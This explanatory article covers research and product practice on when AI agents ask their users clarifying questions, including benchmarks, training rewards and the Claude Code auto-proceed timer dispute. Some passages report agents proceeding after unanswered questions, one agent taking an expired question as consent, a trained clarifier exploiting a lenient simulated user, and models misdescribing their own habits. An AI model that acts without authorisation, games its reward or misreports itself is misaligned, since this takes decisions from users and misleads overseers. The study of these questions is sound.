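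Gulati and colleagues conclude that questions about inputs can wait longer, up to about halfway through a task, but their figures support this only weakly. In the tool tasks, being told about a missing input gained 13 points at the 10 per cent mark and 3 at the 30 per cent mark, so this information lost about three quarters of its value over the same stretch as information about the goal did. In code repair, the gain from learning an input fell faster than that from learning the goal. Each column of results covers 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so a few lucky or unlucky runs could produce differences of this size.

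Their summary also states that an answer in the second half of a task leaves the agent worse off than no answer at all. The code repair results contradict this. Even information given after 90 per cent of the steps raised success by 12 points for inputs and 25 for goals. Some repairs normally took only one step, so all five timings were identical for them, which made late answers look more useful than they were. But agents can also undo a change to code, so a late correction may still be useful. In the tool tasks, the only noticeable loss was for inputs at 90 per cent, about two cases out of 28.

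Late answers also waste work. On the third benchmark, which simulates office jobs, agents wasted none of their early steps when the information came 10 per cent of the way through the task, but 21.7 per cent when it came 90 per cent of the way through. In code repair, the average number of wasted steps rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These figures are upper limits, because they count every step that an agent with full instructions wouldn't have taken, including some useful exploration. When models could choose when to ask, those that asked did so 43 to 50 per cent of the way through on average, which is late for a question about the goal.

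### Sixty seconds to answer

In this experiment, the information always arrived, without burdening anyone. Real users may be in a meeting or asleep. Anthropic tried to deal with this in Claude Code 2.1.198, released on 1 July 2026. In earlier versions, an agent that asked a question waited for the user to answer before continuing. In the new version, if the user hadn't responded after 60 seconds, the tool sent the model a message that they might be away, with an instruction to "proceed using your best judgment".

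nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, an opinion piece based on a long analysis by the developer Olaf Alders, describes how this worked. For the first 40 seconds the question looked like any other, and a countdown appeared only for the last 20. If someone had answered part of a set of questions and then stepped away, the tool submitted what they had entered and the model guessed the rest. Requests for permission had no timer.

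Anthropic didn't announce the change. Its release notes, *v2.1.198*, leave it out, although they mention that background agents would now submit finished code as a draft for review instead of stopping to ask. On 2 July, a user, Aleksey Nogin, reported the timer on GitHub, where the report drew 384 thumbs-up and 143 comments. At the time, users could turn the timer off only with an undocumented setting they learned about from one another. Anthropic reversed the default in version 2.1.200, which came out on 3 July according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026). Claude Code now waits indefinitely unless the user chooses a limit of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes.

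Thariq Shihipar, who built the question tool and made the change, explained the change on the forum Hacker News, in a discussion of Alders's analysis. He said people had complained that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and that colleagues at Anthropic had liked the timer. He apologised for not making the timer optional and for leaving it out of the release notes, and added that the tool was never meant as a "safety gate", though some users treated it as one.

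Even Alders accepted that the timer addressed a real problem, having sometimes left Claude Code alone for hours and come back to find that it had stopped early on to ask a question. Others in the discussion argued that the models are now good enough to choose for themselves and let the user correct them later. One person's more serious argument for the timer was that anyone who relies on the model's questions to prevent a disaster is relying on the model to notice that it should ask, and would be safer limiting what the agent can do.

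Some of the objections were about the length of the timer. One user was looking up the answer in documentation on a second monitor, and turned back to find that the agent had moved on. A short timer is most likely to cut off the people who are thinking hardest about the question, because careful answers take longer. Others worried that the agent could overwrite work they hadn't saved in their version history, or use up their allowance building the wrong thing. The timer was riskiest for people who had switched off permission requests so that the agent could run unattended. For them, as nocode.tech points out, a question such as whether to use the test system or the live one was their last chance to intervene.

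Both sides had a good case because they had different questions in mind. One commenter observed that the tool handled authorisation, missing information and preferences, and that these shouldn't share one timeout. If the agent picks the wrong name for a menu while the developer is away, the developer can rename it later, but may not be able to repair the damage if the agent picks the live database.

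Other coding agents have had similar trouble. In *Codex Auto-Answers Questions*, a guide from a company that sells tools for agents, Mercer (2026) reports that Codex could also answer its own planning questions after 60 seconds, and that at the end of July OpenAI still offered no setting to prevent this. In the bug report *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes questions that expired after anything from 44 seconds to about three hours. The user reports that the agent then received exactly the same message as when someone deliberately skips a question, and took it as consent. To respond sensibly to silence, an agent needs software that distinguishes an expired question from a skipped one.

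### Waiting, working and guessing

An agent that gets no answer can wait, do other work in the meantime, or go ahead on an assumption and say so. Suppose a user starts a six-hour job at ten in the evening and goes to bed until six. The agent soon finds two ways to do the job, and thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the user would want the first. If it waits for an answer, it will finish at noon. If it goes ahead with the first, there is a 0.7 chance that the work will be ready when the user gets up. Otherwise it starts again at six and still finishes at noon. Guessing saves 4.2 hours on average, and if a wrong guess has to be cleaned up, guessing is still quicker on average as long as the cleanup takes less than 14 hours.

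Now suppose the user has gone to make coffee and will be back in five minutes. An agent that starts work after one minute gains four minutes if it guessed correctly, or 2.8 on average. If the question has disappeared by the time the user returns, and they don't discover the mistake until the job is finished, a wrong guess wastes six hours, or 1.8 hours on average. If the question is still on the screen, the user can answer it, and a wrong guess wastes only four minutes of work. The agent should therefore keep the question open while it works. OpenClaw describes questions from Codex that stay visible while Codex keeps working, with a late answer reaching it as an ordinary message.

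A minute of silence is also poor evidence that someone has left. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that the user is at their desk and will answer within five minutes, with every moment equally likely, and a 0.2 chance that they have gone for the night. After one minute without an answer, the probability that they are still there is 0.64/0.84, or about 76 per cent. After four minutes it is 44 per cent, and after five it is zero. Waiting a few more minutes barely delays a job that takes all night. OpenClaw's agent waits 15 minutes by default before it uses its own judgment.

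While it waits, an agent can often do work that it will need whatever the answer is, such as writing tests that either design would have to pass. If the options are quick to produce, it can prepare both and let the principal choose. If it has to pick one, the option that is easiest to reverse may be a better default than the one the principal most likely wants. For example, it might keep the old file even though the principal probably wants it gone.

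If the user doesn't answer a question about a preference, the agent in Codex's Plan mode takes the option it recommended and records it in the plan as an assumption. That is fairly safe, because the agent can't change anything until the user has had a chance to read the plan. OpenAI's instructions are less clear about important questions. OpenAI tells the agent not to plan while any "high-impact ambiguity" remains, but also to go ahead with its recommendation if a question about a preference goes unanswered. The first instruction should take priority, since a user who skims a long plan may not notice before work begins that the agent has made their most important decision for them.

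An agent can't treat silence as authorisation. If it asks whether it may delete a database and gets no reply, it has no more permission than before, however long it waits. It can leave the database alone and work on something else. OpenClaw has a comparable rule for steps that only a person can take, such as signing in to a website. If nobody takes the step, everything that depends on it stays blocked, but the agent can continue with the rest. Mercer suggests that Codex users instruct the agent to take the narrowest option in read-only research if it gets no reply, but to stop before purchases, deletions and messages to other people.

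A user can agree in advance that the agent may proceed without an answer. Someone who sets Claude Code's timer to five minutes has chosen to let it use its judgment when they don't reply, within any limits they have set on its actions. The users who got the timer on 1 July without being told had not made that choice. For approvals, Anthropic has moved further towards advance permission. It announced in an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that in most Claude apps an automated check would by default review the agent's actions in new sessions, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. Such a check can identify dangerous actions, but it can't determine which of two safe designs the user would prefer.

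Waiting can do irreversible harm too. Suppose one seat is left on the two o'clock flight, the change costs 90 dollars, and the traveller is in a meeting until one. By then someone else may have bought the seat. If the airline will hold it for an hour for free, the agent should take the hold and leave the question open. If not, and the traveller hasn't authorised the fee, the agent has to risk losing the seat. The traveller could have avoided that risk by authorising the fee in advance.

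## How well do current agents know when to ask?

Rules about when to ask help an agent only if it notices that information is missing. In spring 2026, the leading models often didn't notice. On one demanding test, agents that could complete most tasks with full information completed fewer than a third when they had to ask for part of it. Models released since then have done much better, but the test covers only some of the questions an agent may need to ask its principal.

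### Early tests of ambiguity

Researchers began with single questions. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) took 14,042 questions from an existing collection and found that more than half were ambiguous. A model had to find every plausible answer and rewrite the question to fit each one, so it could score perfectly without ever asking what someone meant. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) had models ask the user a clarifying question instead, and supplied a suitable one for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions.

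*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) collected about 12,000 queries covering eight types of ambiguity. Models had to decide whether each query was ambiguous and, if it was, write a clarifying question. ChatGPT did better than versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, but none was reliable. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly, and may have made the smaller models overconfident.

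These models had no tools, so the test couldn't show whether they would ask the user for things they could look up. A question is the correct response in the benchmark to both "Suggest me some gifts for my mother" and "Find the price of Samsung Chromecast". The first request needs an answer from the user, but for the second, an agent with a search engine could find out that Chromecast is a Google product.

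Each problem in *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) lacks one fact needed to solve it. For example, nobody can work out how many eggs Janet has left after eating one without knowing how many she started with. The model picks the question to ask from a list. The leading models of the time were right more than 80 per cent of the time on school mathematics, but less than half the time on logic puzzles and on planning how to stack blocks. They still did far better than chance on both, since random picking would take an average of about six attempts to find a useful question in the logic puzzles and more than 18 in the planning problems. Models sometimes solved the complete version of a problem but couldn't identify the missing fact in the incomplete one, so the two skills are at least partly separate. The benchmark leaves out personal preferences because no single question about them is the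 right one.

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, focuses on preferences. In it, 11 models planned trips for a simulated traveller who revealed preferences gradually and only by implication, such as by mentioning a tightly packed schedule to suggest a direct flight. When the models could recommend only one option for each part of the trip, none drew out more than 26.3 per cent of the preferences by asking.

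But asking more didn't always lead to a better score. In a second version, models could recommend several options and the benchmark counted only the best. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.71 out of 1, after learning 15 per cent of the preferences, while Claude 4 Sonnet learned 42 per cent and scored 0.61. A model could evidently do well by covering many possibilities instead of finding out what the traveller wanted.

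### How HiL-Bench works

On real projects, people often discover what they don't know only after they have started work. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) recreates this with 150 software tasks and 150 tasks in which the agent turns a question into a database query. The researchers, at Scale AI, took tasks that leading models could already do and planted three to five gaps in each, 1,131 in all.

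| Kind of gap | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | A request to count "quick pit stops" doesn't give a time limit |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | A question covers "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently |
| Contradiction | 22% | A request for figures on northern California schools names southern ones |

Every gap had to meet seven criteria. It had to be realistic, fit the task, and prevent a correct solution until someone resolved it. It also had to have exactly one correct resolution, which the agent couldn't guess, find in its files or infer from the answer to another gap. The researchers excluded anything with a common default, such as trying a failed connection three times, because an experienced programmer might guess it. When they tested each task, models that lacked the missing information and couldn't ask for it had to fail at least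 95 per cent of the time, and at least one model with all the answers had to succeed about 90 per cent of the time.

The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, compares each question with the planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the stored answer. Otherwise, it receives only the words "irrelevant question". Vague questions count as irrelevant. Llama recognised 91 per cent of the questions that humans had labelled relevant, so it would occasionally have rejected a good question.

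The benchmark scores the questions as well as the finished work:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 4/5, or 80 per cent, and its precision is 4/50, or 8 per cent. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5 per cent, whereas the simple average of precision and recall is 44 per cent. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with four questions would score 89 per cent.

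If *q* questions resolve *h* of *k* gaps and every relevant question resolves a different one, Ask-F1 simplifies to 2*h*/(*q* + *k*). Another question with probability *p* of resolving a new gap changes the score, on average, to 2(*h* + *p*)/(*q* + *k* + 1). This is an improvement if *p* is greater than *h*/(*q* + *k*), which is half the current score. To raise its expected score, an agent at 50 per cent should therefore ask another question if the question has more than a one in four chance of resolving a new gap.

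Like information gain, this threshold doesn't account for the stakes. That matters little in HiL-Bench, where any unresolved gap makes the task fail, but it would matter more in ordinary work.

### What happened when agents had to ask

Trinh and colleagues compared four models in the same basic software framework. The "completed" columns show how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and task | Completed with full information | Completed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
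|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
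| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, but its success rate still fell from 90.7 to 39.3 per cent on database queries and from 69.1 to 9.4 per cent on software. The fall is steep partly because an agent fails a task if it misses a single gap. If an agent has a 61 per cent chance of resolving each of four gaps, independently, it will resolve all four in only about 14 per cent of attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 36 per cent of the time. That is close to Claude's result on database queries, even though Claude resolved most of the gaps. The same calculation would give GPT-5.4 less than 1 per cent, far below its actual 17.3, so its successes were evidently uneven. It probably found every gap in some tasks and almost none in others.

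All four models missed most of the gaps in the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the models have learned so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill a gap with the usual solution without recognising it as a gap. A business's private definition of a term, which a database query may depend on, is easier to recognise as missing. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

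In a test of whether agents need to start work before they can tell what to ask, Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the database tasks with only the written request and the simulated colleague. It could not inspect the database or the company's documents. The share of gaps it resolved fell from 61 to 11 per cent. The fall was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself. This supports letting an agent explore first, because one that asks all its questions before looking at anything would miss most of the gaps in these tasks.

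### How different models failed

Trinh and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models usually failed because they didn't detect that they needed help. They asked between one and two questions per task, although an average task had nearly four gaps. On database tasks, most of their tool failures involved using the right tool with the wrong details. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to find places with "stable economic conditions", even though the company's documents stated that the column didn't exist. The pattern hardly changed when these models were given someone to ask.

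Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was stuck more often than the other models, but didn't always act on it. It used two to five times as much text as they did while exploring, and sometimes never ran the query it needed. It was the only model to state explicitly that a task was impossible, but it then submitted an answer anyway. The paper reports that this happened in 45 per cent of one class of Claude's failures, but that is only nine cases out of 20, from runs in which Claude had nobody to ask. When it could ask, the figure was eight out of 20.

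Gemini 3.1 Pro asked too many questions on database tasks, averaging 6.6, of which only about a third were relevant. The answers did help it act, though. When it had no one to ask, 56 per cent of its tool failures came from never taking the decisive step. When it could ask, that fell to 18 per cent, and most of the other failures came from taking the step with the wrong details. However, the 18 per cent figure is based on only 17 failures, and Gemini showed no such improvement on software tasks.

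### Newer models and commercial products

Later models improved quickly. In Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking of 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. GPT-6 Astra has 65.3 and Gemini 4 Argon 62.0. The scores have no label, but they appear to be the share of all 300 tasks that a model completed in at least one of three attempts.

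Comparing these figures directly with the paper's would exaggerate the progress. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 in the ranking but 24 in the paper for both kinds of task combined, so the set-up has probably changed. The best score in the ranking is about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6, which is still a large improvement in less than a year.

Some of the improvement may come from training on similar tasks, since two thirds of the tasks are public and Trinh and colleagues had already shown that such training can raise a model's score. The ranking also doesn't show how many needless questions the new models ask. It allows three attempts at each task, while a user normally gets one. On the simplified assumptions used above, an agent that resolves about 80 per cent of gaps would complete 80 per cent of the tasks in three attempts, but only about 41 per cent in a single attempt.

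A model may also ask less inside a commercial product than in a research framework. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in several coding agents in May. With each product's standard instructions, GPT-5.5 completed 7 per cent of the tasks in Codex, compared with 29 per cent in the original framework, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 3 per cent in Claude Code, compared with 27 per cent. This is partly because some products discourage or prevent questions once the agent has started making changes, as Codex's instructions for Execute mode do.

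The researchers then changed the instructions and gave the agents the benchmark's own tool for asking. When they told Codex that it would fail if it didn't ask, it completed 53 per cent of the tasks and asked an average of 4.7 questions, up from 0.5. Similar wording raised Claude Code only to 12 per cent, and its best result with any instructions was 15 per cent. It responded better when they didn't let it skip a question just because it thought the code implied the answer.

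That instruction works in HiL-Bench because the code never contains the answer. In an ordinary project, an agent that distrusted the code would keep asking the developer for answers that the code often contains.

### What HiL-Bench leaves out

HiL-Bench mainly tests whether an agent can find hidden answers, because every gap has exactly one correct resolution. For example, the simulated colleague always knows how many seconds count as a quick pit stop. A real analyst might not have decided, and HiL-Bench cannot reward an agent for helping them choose a limit. It also doesn't test whether an agent asks for permission when it already has all the facts.

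Every task in the benchmark also contains something to ask about. An agent that always asked a few pointed questions could therefore score well, even if it also asked them when nothing was missing. Ask-F1 penalises irrelevant questions within these tasks, but measuring restraint also requires tasks with nothing missing, which is why some researchers test agents on matched pairs of complete and incomplete tasks. In the customer-service runs that PROUR's developers labelled, only about one uncertain step in nine needed the user's input, so an agent that had learned to expect four gaps in every task would ask too many questions there.

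The scoring also discourages agents from combining questions, because an agent that asks about two gaps in one question gets the answer to only one. A busy colleague might well prefer one message with four short questions to four separate interruptions.

### Asking, assuming or failing to notice

When agents write research reports, the missing details are less clearly defined, and a wrong guess doesn't cause an error. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first examined how three junior researchers revised their questions after getting unsatisfactory reports. The researchers had most often left out the scope, such as the period or population, followed by technical terms and preferences about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks and judged each report by how well it answered the original question.

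These are the results for the largest benchmark, ResearchQA, after removing all three kinds of detail:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing | Quality with the full question | Quality with details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi-DR | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.84 | 0.33 |

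GPT-5.4 asked for clarification most often, but mainly when the question was missing nearly all its detail. When only the scope was missing, it asked 1.7 per cent of the time. On a benchmark of broader research tasks, DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51 per cent of its reports but asked in only 1 per cent.

A user might not notice that a report had missed the point, because its citations supported its claims about as well as before. One question was about an inhaled drug for controlling bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the operation wasn't mentioned, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

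But these figures probably understate how perceptive the agents were. A shortened question can still be complete. When Wen and colleagues removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about how a drug treats eczema, the answer still got full marks, and an agent had no particular reason to suspect that anything was missing. Nobody had told the agents that questions might be incomplete. The study also counted an agent as asking only if it asked instead of writing the report.

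In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no sign of noticing the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may have tended to notice the gap when the question was especially unclear, so the result doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse. A stated assumption also lets the reader see at once if the agent has misunderstood, a benefit that the quality score doesn't measure.

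How agents handle missing information also depends on who made them. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, running each task three times with a simulated user. They recorded how each agent responded to the first missing fact that could have changed the result. Most of the larger GPT and Claude models tended to go ahead and state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often went ahead without stating them. If an agent doesn't mention that it assumed the user has a car, a user who relies on buses might book a hotel before finding out that the itinerary requires driving.

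The study describes how the models tend to respond but doesn't rate their responses. When a parent asked how to limit a child's tablet use automatically, Claude asked which device it was, while GPT gave instructions for several. Some parents would welcome the question, while others would rather find the instructions for their device themselves.

Such habits can be hard to change with instructions. Song and colleagues told two of Google's Gemma models to handle missing information in the way they normally used least. The larger model did so in 11.6 per cent of cases, up from 1.6 per cent, while the smaller one stayed at 1.6 per cent. When told to use decorative symbols such as emoji throughout, the larger model went from doing so 16.5 per cent of the time to 98.4 per cent.

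Models also describe their own habits poorly, so finding out how often an agent will ask requires watching it work. Song and colleagues gave 14 models a multiple-choice questionnaire about what they typically do. When asked when they seek the user's input, the models chose "both before and after giving a first answer" in 91.4 per cent of answers, but they did this in only 15.9 per cent of actual tasks. When asked about missing information, they chose "go ahead and state the assumptions" in 62.1 per cent of answers, but did so 35.5 per cent of the time.

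## Can agents be trained to ask the right questions?

Instructions did little to change how the Gemma models handled missing information. Training can do more, and it probably contributes to the behavior, because the usual ways of training a language model discourage the model from asking questions.

### Why models learn not to ask

Developers usually refine a language model by having raters compare pairs of replies and training it to write the kind they prefer. The raters judge each reply without seeing the conversation it would lead to. Suppose 60 per cent of customers who want a later flight mean one this evening. A rater who has that reading in mind will probably prefer a reply that offers evening flights to one that asks, "This evening or tomorrow?" Raters then prefer the guess in about 60 per cent of comparisons, and the model learns to guess, even though the guess is wrong for the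 other 40 per cent of customers.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) measured how training affects "grounding acts", the clarifying questions, follow-ups and acknowledgements people use to check that they understand each other. The longer the experimenters trained Mistral models on preferences, the less the models' use of these acts matched people's (the correlation averaged −0.79). A second method of preference training reduced the models' use of these acts by 7 per cent on average, and how closely it matched people's by 39 per cent. Training the models to imitate example conversations had no clear effect.

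Developers also train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can encourage guessing. Suppose a coding task leaves out a setting that has ten plausible values, and nobody is available to answer questions. An agent that guesses succeeds one time in ten, while an agent that stops to ask always fails. Training reinforces what the agent did in its successful attempts, so it reinforces guessing.

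An agent may not learn to ask questions even when someone is available to answer them. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about company accounts and gave it a simulated user to ask. When they rewarded only the final answer, the model asked about just 8.7 per cent of the ambiguous questions. It never asked anything at the start of this training, and a model can't learn that asking helps unless it tries it.

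### Judging a question by what it leads to

Researchers first tried judging a question only after the conversation had continued. Zhang, Knox and Choi, in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), simulated the user's reply and the model's next answer, then used the result to choose the preferred response. In the flight example, asking leads to the right flight for every user, so the question is preferred to the guess. Models trained this way answered better than models trained on single replies, and could learn when a question was worth asking.

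In *STaR-GATE* (2024), Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues had a model question a simulated person whose preferences it couldn't see. A second model, which could see them, wrote an ideal answer. The researchers trained the first model on the questions that made this answer more likely, then repeated the process. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Wu, Galley and colleagues scored each reply by simulating several more turns of conversation, with a deduction for length.

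These methods were designed for chatbots. An agent with tools also has to learn which questions it could answer for itself.

### Rewarding relevant questions

To train such an agent, Trinh and colleagues turned HiL-Bench's score into a reward. The agent gains 0.3 for each question that targets one of the planted gaps, and loses 0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats one already answered. At the end it gains the share of gaps it asked about, so finding three out of four adds 0.75. If *p* is the probability that a question is relevant, its expected step reward is

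0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.4p − 0.1

which is positive if *p* is above 0.25. The final term lowers this threshold. In a task with four gaps, each new gap adds another 0.25 at the end, so a question is worth 0.65*p* − 0.1 and is worthwhile if *p* is above about 15 per cent. An agent that found all four gaps could ask 21 useless questions as well and still earn more than one that asked nothing.

The reward therefore discourages needless questions less than Ask-F1 usually does. If an agent's Ask-F1 is already 46 per cent, another question needs a 23 per cent chance of finding a new gap to raise that score. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the agent completes the task. The agent therefore gains nothing by guessing a missing value correctly, but it also gets the same reward whether or not it uses the answers.

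Trinh and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-32B on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and tested each copy on 30 unseen tasks of each kind. The chart of their results gives these figures, where "completed" means that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Test tasks | Ask-F1 before training | Ask-F1 after training on the other kind of task | Ask-F1 after training on the same kind | Completed before training | Completed after training on the same kind |
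|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 30% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Software | 4% | 12% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

Training on one kind of task improved the model on the other kind almost half as much as direct training did. The gain in completed tasks is less impressive: with 30 test tasks, it is about four more database tasks and two more software tasks.

### Did the model learn when to ask, or just to ask more?

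In *HiL-Bench*, a blog post about the research, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) call the transfer between the two kinds of task their most important finding. They conclude that the model learned "to detect unresolvable uncertainty and act on it".

A simpler explanation is that the trained agent learned to ask more often. If half of an agent's questions are relevant and each task has four gaps, asking 0.9 questions per task gives an Ask-F1 of 18 per cent, while asking 3.4 gives 46 per cent, even though the agent is no better at judging what to ask. A habit of asking would also transfer easily between the database and software tasks, because they share the same tool for asking and have nearly the same number of gaps. Being willing to ask can help a lot on this benchmark even without training, as Codex's results showed when Trinh and colleagues told it that it had to ask.

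Trinh and colleagues found that training raised both the share of questions that were relevant and the share of gaps that the model found, so the model can't have learned only to ask more questions. The benchmark counts a question as irrelevant if the model could have found the answer in its files, so some of the improvement may come from judging better what it can look up. But the benchmark also counts vague questions as irrelevant, so the model could have made the same gain by wording its questions more precisely.

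Testing the trained model on complete tasks would help settle the matter, but the researchers report no such test. The training also used only tasks with gaps. Suppose that asking about a default value finds a gap in 40 per cent of them. The question then earns an average reward of 0.06, and the model learns to ask it. If nine out of ten tasks had been complete, the same question would have found a gap only 4 per cent of the time and lost 0.084 on average. Adding complete tasks could therefore teach the model to ask fewer needless questions without any change to the reward.

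### Rewarding information about the user's goal

HiL-Bench's reward needs a list of planted gaps, which ordinary conversations don't have. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead reward a question for making the user's true goal easier to predict. They train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to assist a larger agent in τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. After each of the agent's tool calls, this "clarifier" either stays silent or asks one question. They instruct it not to ask for anything the tools can retrieve.

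Let *x* be the conversation so far, *Q* the question, *A* the answer, *G* the user's full goal and *L* the length of the goal in words or word fragments. The reward, which has the same form as PROUR's, is

R = (1/L) · [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

In one example, a shopper wants to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones and pay with a gift card. If the clarifier asks the shopper to confirm the exchange, the shopper only repeats what they have already said, and the reward is −0.05. If it asks how they want to pay, they give the gift card number, and the reward is 0.65. A reward of 0.65 means that each fragment of the goal became almost twice as likely on average.

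Leaving out the division by *L*, Bayes' theorem turns the reward into

log [P(A | G, Q, x) / P(A | Q, x)]

A question therefore gets a higher reward if users with other goals would be unlikely to give this user's answer. If two goals are equally likely and the answer settles which is right, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If every user would give the same answer, the reward is zero. The average reward over the possible answers is the question's information gain.

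The clarifier first learned to exploit the simulated user by repeatedly asking questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", which the cooperative user answered by revealing the next part of the goal. Deng and colleagues then trained it with a stricter simulated user, like PROUR's, that revealed nothing when asked vague questions. This stopped the exploit, though a real customer might well have something useful to add when asked such a question.

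These are the results on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, with Qwen3-8B as the main agent:

| Clarifier | Shop tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Rewarded when a language model rates its questions highly | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Rewarded for how likely the goal is after the answer | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
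| Rewarded for the increase in the goal's likelihood | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| None, but the user explains everything at the start | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0 |

Training clearly reduced the number of questions, from 4.2 per task to 1.3. It is harder to tell whether it made the remaining questions more useful. With the trained clarifier, the agent completed about two more shop tasks and one or two more airline tasks than it did with no clarifier. There wasn't much room for improvement, because this agent failed at least 80 per cent of the time even when the user explained everything.

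One comparison is also puzzling, because the training method did much worse when its scores didn't subtract how likely the goal was before the question. The method generates several questions at the same point in a conversation and reinforces those that score above the group's average. That earlier likelihood is the same for the whole group, so subtracting it lowers every score equally and shouldn't affect which questions the method reinforces. Perhaps the two versions gave different scores to a decision not to ask, or perhaps differences of this size can arise by chance.

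Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, with most of the gain in airline tasks, which it hadn't seen in training. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent that improved most, an untrained Qwen3-8B clarifier did just as well (39.6 per cent against 39.7) but asked 2.7 questions per task, compared with 0.7 for the trained one.

### Questions the tools could have answered

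Deng and colleagues' instructions forbid questions that the tools could answer, but their reward can encourage such questions because it depends on whether the information is new to the clarifier, regardless of whether it was available elsewhere. For example, the sneaker shopper's goal includes an order number. If the clarifier asks for the number before the agent has looked it up, the answer makes the goal more likely and earns a reward.

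In one example the paper presents as a success, the clarifier asks the customer something the agent could have looked up. The customer says that they have already added travel insurance to a booking but can't see it. The clarifier asks whether the booking has insurance, and the agent then checks the reservation and finds that it doesn't.

A better reward would compare the user's answer with what the agent could have found on its own. For example, the agent could first make every harmless search that seems relevant, then earn a reward only for what the user's answer added to the results. This would make training slower, but it would stop rewarding the clarifier for asking customers for information that is already in the airline's records.

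### Rewarding the decision to ask

Li, Wu and Meng's method, CIGAsk, has separate rewards for the wording of a question and the decision to ask it. To judge the wording, a model that doesn't change during training estimates how likely the correct answer is with the user's reply in the conversation, and again with the reply removed:

IG = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

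The question stays in both versions, so the model gets no reward for hints it wrote into the question. The result is limited to between −0.5 and 2, then multiplied by 0.3. In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the table has figures for two years. A model that was prompted but not trained to ask questions replied, "Could you provide more context?", got no useful information and gave the wrong figure. CIGAsk's model asked which period the user meant and gave the right one.

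To judge the decision, the researchers use labels that mark each of the user's questions as ambiguous or clear:

| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

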